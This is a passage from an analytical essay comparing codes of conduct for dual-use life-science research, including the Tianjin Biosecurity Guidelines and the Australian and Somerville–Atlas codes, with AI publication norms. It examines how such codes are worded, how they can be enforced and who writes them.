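- *The germ bomb.* The CIA tested its old Soviet bomb with a harmless substitute for the germs, but the draft forbids building devices designed to spread biological agents for hostile use, even for defensive purposes. This project is clearly out.
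- *The anthrax strain.* Under the draft, governments should disavow making new agents to assess a threat, even if they change only one gene. But the draft defines "novel" as not previously existing, and the stated aim was to test vaccines against a variant that Russian scientists had already identified. Officials could argue that the strain was not new.
- *The bioweapons plant.* No part of the draft clearly covers the Pentagon's attempt to find out whether someone could build one, although its objection to secrecy about the types and locations of defence work might apply.

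The draft therefore contains one clear answer, one arguable answer and one that is mostly missing. It improves on item 12, but the governments that run such programmes would have had good reason to reject it. Rappert expected states to have difficulty agreeing on criteria for acceptable biodefence. States may sometimes need vague wording to reach any agreement at all.

Somebody has to apply a code even when its wording is clear. Rappert quoted two critics who pointed out that the United States had called other countries proliferators for activities similar to its own. He thought that whether people accept an activity depends partly on who has the power to impose or resist a judgement, and suggested that national and perhaps international bodies could advise on difficult cases.

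The NeurIPS code contains a similar conflict. Under one item, authors should release high-risk models with safeguards that allow for controlled use. Under another, it is important for authors to make information such as code and weights accessible so that outsiders can scrutinise the system. A developer could therefore cite the code either for keeping a model's weights private or for publishing them. Unlike the Australian society's code, the NeurIPS code has reviewers who can decide between the two items.

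### Whether a short code can be enforceable

Anyone can remember "Don't build a germ bomb", but almost no biologist needs to hear it. Rappert gives it as an example of a vague provision that would be of little use, though its vagueness is probably not the main problem, since it is usually fairly obvious whether someone has built a germ bomb.

A short rule can be precise enough to enforce if it names an act that other people can see. For example, invoices would show if the protein designers broke their promise about DNA suppliers. In most dual-use research, there is no such act to name because the harm depends on what somebody else does later.

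The best solution is probably a procedural rule. A code could require scientists to consult a safety committee before starting any project in NSABB's seven categories. Scientists would have to remember only one sentence, and the committee could keep the list up to date. Institutions could penalize scientists for failing to consult the committee, which is much easier to prove than poor judgement about risk. Some researchers would still fail to recognise their work on the list, as the 2007 survey suggests, and the committee might make bad decisions.

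In a short code, a single word can also decide who breaches it. The InterAcademy Partnership statement tells scientists to refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". The mousepox, poliovirus and bird-flu experiments all had some claimed benefit, so none of them would breach it. Without "only", the same sentence might rule out much of microbiology.

The Australian ban applies to people who act "knowingly", while Somerville and Atlas's code also covers those who contribute "recklessly" to making biological agents that have no peaceful justification. Adding "recklessly" extends the ban to careless researchers, whom a penalty is much more likely to influence than people who intend harm. But it also makes a disciplinary panel's job harder, because recklessness is a matter of degree. Even a short code that uses such words needs somebody to build up a body of decisions about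 what they mean.

### How the authors' position may affect the text

Somerville and Atlas could be strict partly because only two people had to agree. Their code uses "must" throughout, and it allows scientists to break a law if obeying it would be unethical. But two academics cannot require anyone to follow their code, so the code could bind scientists only if an organisation adopted it.

A professional society can make demands of its members, but it also needs to keep them, so when they disagree it has a reason to choose wording that both sides can accept. Rappert describes how divided the American Society for Microbiology was in 1970, after President Nixon had decided to end the production of biological weapons. A resolution at its annual meeting called for converting offensive facilities to peaceful uses, while the society's president, R. Hungate, supported further research into biological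 warfare, partly because he said it could help prevent disease. The society's vaguely worded code of 1985 did not settle the question.

Societies may also want to protect the profession's reputation. Under the Australian code, members must bring credit to microbiology and avoid "unwarranted statements" about the character or integrity of their colleagues. A member who suspects a colleague but cannot prove it might reasonably worry about breaking that rule. The code promises support to members who get into difficulty for following it, but does not require them to report misuse. Somerville and Atlas's code and the academies' statement both call on scientists to raise concerns.

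The academies' five principles have by far the broadest support of the life-science texts. More than 60 academies endorsed them, including those of India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and the United States, Russia and China. The mild wording presumably made endorsement easier, since an academy gives up very little by opposing research that has only harmful consequences.

However, the kind of organisation that wrote a code is not enough to predict its content. Oeschger and Jenal compared eight codes and guidance documents on misuse, including two that large German research organisations published only three years apart. The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes, proposes that scientists sometimes change how they communicate results, and that they avoid research with disproportionate risks entirely, even when it is legal. The DFG, which funds research, stresses the importance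 of unrestricted communication.

Companies do not always want the weakest rules. Rappert notes that industry representatives in Britain and the United States supported some formal regulation over voluntary codes, arguing that codes would probably be ineffective. He suggests that companies already under heavy regulation may prefer precise rules to open-ended ethical commitments. With a precise rule, a company also knows when it has done enough.

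Companies can influence a voluntary code without writing it, because the drafters want them to sign. Anyone drafting the next version of the EU's code might be tempted to soften it to win over Meta and xAI. The temptation should be weaker in the EU than elsewhere, since the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

### How universities, academies and two governments produced the Tianjin text

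The Tianjin Guidelines began as a model code that experts at Tianjin University drafted and that China and Pakistan submitted to BWC members in 2016, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021). At a 2018 workshop in Tianjin, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the BWC's annual meetings, suggested naming the proposal after the city.

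In January 2021 the university began working on a new draft with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership. The Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* says the three worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The State Department also supported the American side of the project, according to the Center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

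The drafting was quick. On 8 April, 21 scientists and experts on research governance met online to discuss a draft, and also sent written comments. Seven weeks later they met again and agreed on the text. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the participants came from 15 countries, while Wang and colleagues say 16. The figure of more than 20 countries in the press report is probably the number of people, not countries.

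Wang and colleagues, of Tianjin University, describe the guidelines as "formulated and endorsed by the international scientific community". That is rather generous. About 20 outside experts commented on the text. The InterAcademy Partnership's steering committee endorsed it on behalf of the member academies, after another committee had reviewed it. This is a normal way to run a large network, but it does not show that scientists at those academies had discussed or even read the guidelines.

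It also means that few people received the education that drafting a code is supposed to provide. Rappert cites the phrase "a code is nothing, coding is everything", and argues that speed is not very important if the aim is to get scientists thinking about misuse. The organisers might reply that they were writing guidelines for other people's codes, and that each university could hold its own debate when it adapted them. A university that just copied the ten principles into its handbook would miss most of the education that drafting provides.

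Because both governments were involved, the text had a route into diplomacy that Somerville and Atlas did not have. China and Pakistan annexed it to a paper for the BWC's Review Conference, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021) proposed that the conference endorse it and encourage people to use it voluntarily. But a scientific text sponsored by governments can suffer when relations between those governments get worse, as the later arguments over a single verb suggest.

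None of the ten principles in the Tianjin guidelines includes a duty to report. The organisers list the academies' 2005 statement among the documents that inspired the guidelines, and under that statement scientists who learn of violations of the BWC should raise their concerns with the appropriate people. The Tianjin principles do call for oversight mechanisms, and anyone writing a code can add a reporting duty. But a university that followed the guidelines closely could produce a code with no guidance for a scientist who notices a colleague doing something wrong.

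The published accounts of the drafting do not explain why the principle disappeared. Governments may have been responsible, since officials who run secret programmes may not want to encourage whistleblowers, but the accounts do not support that conclusion. The organisers could settle the matter by publishing the successive drafts and the participants' comments.

### Should scientists write their own codes?

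The main argument for letting scientists write their own codes is that they understand the work. The Swiss participants told Oeschger and Jenal that judging and managing the risk of misuse depends on expert knowledge, so life scientists should handle that risk themselves. An official who has never worked in a laboratory might ban a routine technique or overlook a dangerous one.

Scientists are also more likely to accept rules from their colleagues than from officials, and most respondents to the 2007 survey wanted codes from their professional societies. NSABB's focus groups thought a code should address scientists as fellow professionals and be positive about the value of science. Scientists are probably more likely than government lawyers to write that way.

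However, the Swiss participants who stressed their expertise were sceptical of almost any formal control, including the code their academy had invited them to help create. Most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They may be right, but they are not ideal judges of whether restrictions are needed, because the restrictions would apply to them.

Their expertise is also incomplete. A virologist knows what a virus can do but may not know which groups are trying to obtain one. Rappert points out that scientists cannot be expected to assess security threats by themselves. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* similarly notes that AI researchers rarely have training in risk assessment and may lack the social science knowledge to foresee how people will use their work.

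Both problems are reasons to include other people alongside scientists. NSABB recommended that a team of members of the public and people from several disciplines write and review a code. Bengio and colleagues describe a NeurIPS drafting committee that combined machine-learning researchers with AI ethics specialists and legal scholars. All eight people who wrote the 2021 guidelines later worked on the full code, so the conference kept people with drafting experience.

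The Partnership on AI suggests a pool of outside experts who could advise on difficult publication decisions. It might include ethicists, security specialists, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers, who are used to imagining how technology could go wrong. The group could help write a code as well as apply it. But somebody has to choose the members, and the Partnership worries that review processes can concentrate power and lead to excessive gatekeeping.

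We don't know whether any of these arrangements leads scientists to behave better. The codes in the table also differ in length, date, field and penalty, so even good data on their results would not isolate the effect of who wrote them. Researchers could test whether the stated author affects acceptance by giving scientists the same code but telling some that their professional society wrote it and others that a government department did. They could then compare how often each group consulted a biosafety officer over the following year. A separate experiment could test whether scientists write more lenient codes than outsiders do, by having both groups draft rules for the same cases and a panel rate the drafts without knowing who wrote them.
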